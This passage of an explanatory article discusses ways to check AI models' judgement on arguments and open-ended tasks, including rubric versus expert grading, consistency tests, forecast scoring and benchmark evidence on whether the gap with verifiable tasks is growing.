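| Makes a false factual claim | −2 | Avoided | Avoided |
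| **Rubric score** | | 12 of 15 (80%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| **Expert's centrality × strength** | | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 |

Reply A scores higher on the rubric because it covers more considerations. The expert prefers Reply B because it undermines the reason for the proposal, while Reply A mostly lists costs that the proposal's author already accepts by offering compensation. This disagreement doesn't show that either verdict is mistaken, since Reply A is more useful for learning what is at stake and Reply B for deciding whether the proposal's argument works.

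Either grader could still make an error that the other could point out. If the rubric grader saw the words "on balance" in Reply A and credited it with explaining why one consideration outweighs another, that would be an error, because the reply gives no such explanation. If the expert forgot that the original text also says mixing would slow the unequal build-up of wealth, the expert should lower Reply B's rating, because it doesn't address that point. But if two experts differ only over how much a right to choose one's home should count, neither can show that the other is wrong.

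Cooper and colleagues' experts disagreed in much the same way about a real critique of the proposal. The critique was based on the right to choose where and with whom to live, and the experts gave it overall ratings of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. They disagreed about how far the proposal had already taken this point into account, and discussion didn't resolve the disagreement.

Some errors are clear even in philosophy. Another text contains an argument meant to derive a moral obligation from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique of this argument is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts scored the critique 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, scored it 0.9 and called it devastating.

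We can explain why the model was wrong without settling any question in ethics. Someone can accept that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie has an obligation and still deny that he has one. The second premise introduces the obligation by implying that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The experts scored a critique that made this point between 0.95 and 1.

### Consistency across questions

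A checker can also look for answers that conflict. Suppose a model gives a 40% probability that insects can suffer and, in a separate conversation, a 50% probability that both insects and crabs can. The second claim includes the first, so it can't be more probable. The checker can find this conflict without an answer to whether either animal suffers.

In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe nearly 14,000 such tests generated by models. They use only the 567 that they have checked themselves. In August 2026, even the most consistent model scored well below perfect. The researchers treat a model's inconsistency on a set of questions as a good sign that nobody should trust its reasoning on those questions by default.

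As with factual claims, consistency is weaker evidence than inconsistency, and a model may resolve a conflict between two answers by giving up the better one. Rewording a moral question can also turn it into a different question. GPT-5.2 had no good reason to change its verdict when the men and women swapped places in the car dilemma, but a different verdict might have been reasonable if the second version had made one of the people responsible for the accident.

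### Predictions and results that come later

Arguments about policy usually contain predictions. A defender of relocation may predict that the children who move will do better at school within three years, and a checker can record the prediction and later compare it with what happened. A common measure for forecasts given as probabilities is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone whose 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time will average 0.16 on them, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%.

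Researchers can test some research judgement in a similar way. *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) describes a benchmark in which models design experiments, for instance to find the best way to train another model for a task. A model with better judgement picks more informative experiments, so it reaches the same result with less computing power. Progress on this benchmark sped up around the start of 2026.

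Such tests favour judgements whose results arrive quickly. A research direction that succeeds after ten years would look like a failure after one, and accurate forecasts about next year are only indirect evidence that forecasts about 2060 can be trusted. A score also covers only the factual part of an argument. Even if the children did better at school, people could still disagree about whether the state had the right to move them.

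Forecasts about AI's ability to judge arguments will be easier to score. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models' ratings of critiques would begin to approach the ceiling in about a year. Todd extrapolates from the trend that models will match human experts in the first half of 2028.

### Whether skill carries over from checkable tasks

Developers can train models on mathematics and programming, where a program can score the results, and hope that the models also become better at reasoning about ethics or strategy. Cooper and colleagues looked for evidence of this improvement by comparing ten pairs of models, mostly from 2025. In each pair, one model used the extended "thinking" that developers train mainly on checkable tasks. That model judged critiques better than the other in six pairs, worse in three and equally well in one, and most of the differences were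 small enough to be due to chance.

They suggest that the training doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. The comparison may understate the benefit, though, because the models without extended thinking also wrote out some reasoning before rating a critique. *MOREBENCH* provides separate evidence that carry-over is limited, since scores on mathematics, coding and scientific reasoning did not predict how well models reasoned about moral dilemmas.

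More capable models generally judge arguments better. The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines the ratings of critiques, the consistency tests and multiple-choice questions in decision theory, the study of how to choose between actions. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, compared with an estimated ceiling of 91. Training on checkable tasks and better training on ordinary text may each have contributed to the rise, but the scores don't separate their effects.

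Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98% of the index's decision theory questions, which have an answer key. But every model was still well below the ceiling on rating critiques, where experts take the place of a key. Fable 5 was Anthropic's best model on many other benchmarks but scored below Opus 5 on the index, so general ability doesn't fully determine how well a model judges arguments.

### Whether the gap is growing

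In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their tests, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

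These results are good evidence that a gap exists, but they don't show that it is growing. That would require comparable measurements from at least two dates. Todd argues that people confuse AI being worse at something with AI improving slowly at it, and estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. The rising scores for judging critiques also support Todd.

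Some of Todd's other evidence is weaker. People increasingly prefer AI's creative writing and buy books that AI partly wrote, but this shows what readers like, and a model can learn to please readers without reasoning any better. Benchmarks of research judgement cover only the parts that someone has found a way to score, and AI may improve fastest on those parts.

AI could be improving quickly at open-ended tasks while the gap still grows. In METR's original measurements, the length of task that leading models could complete, measured by how long people take, doubled every four months. Suppose the equivalent length for open-ended tasks doubled every eight months. After two years the first would have grown 64-fold and the second 8-fold, so the ratio between them would be eight times its starting value. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models, which would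 give them measurements from more than one date.
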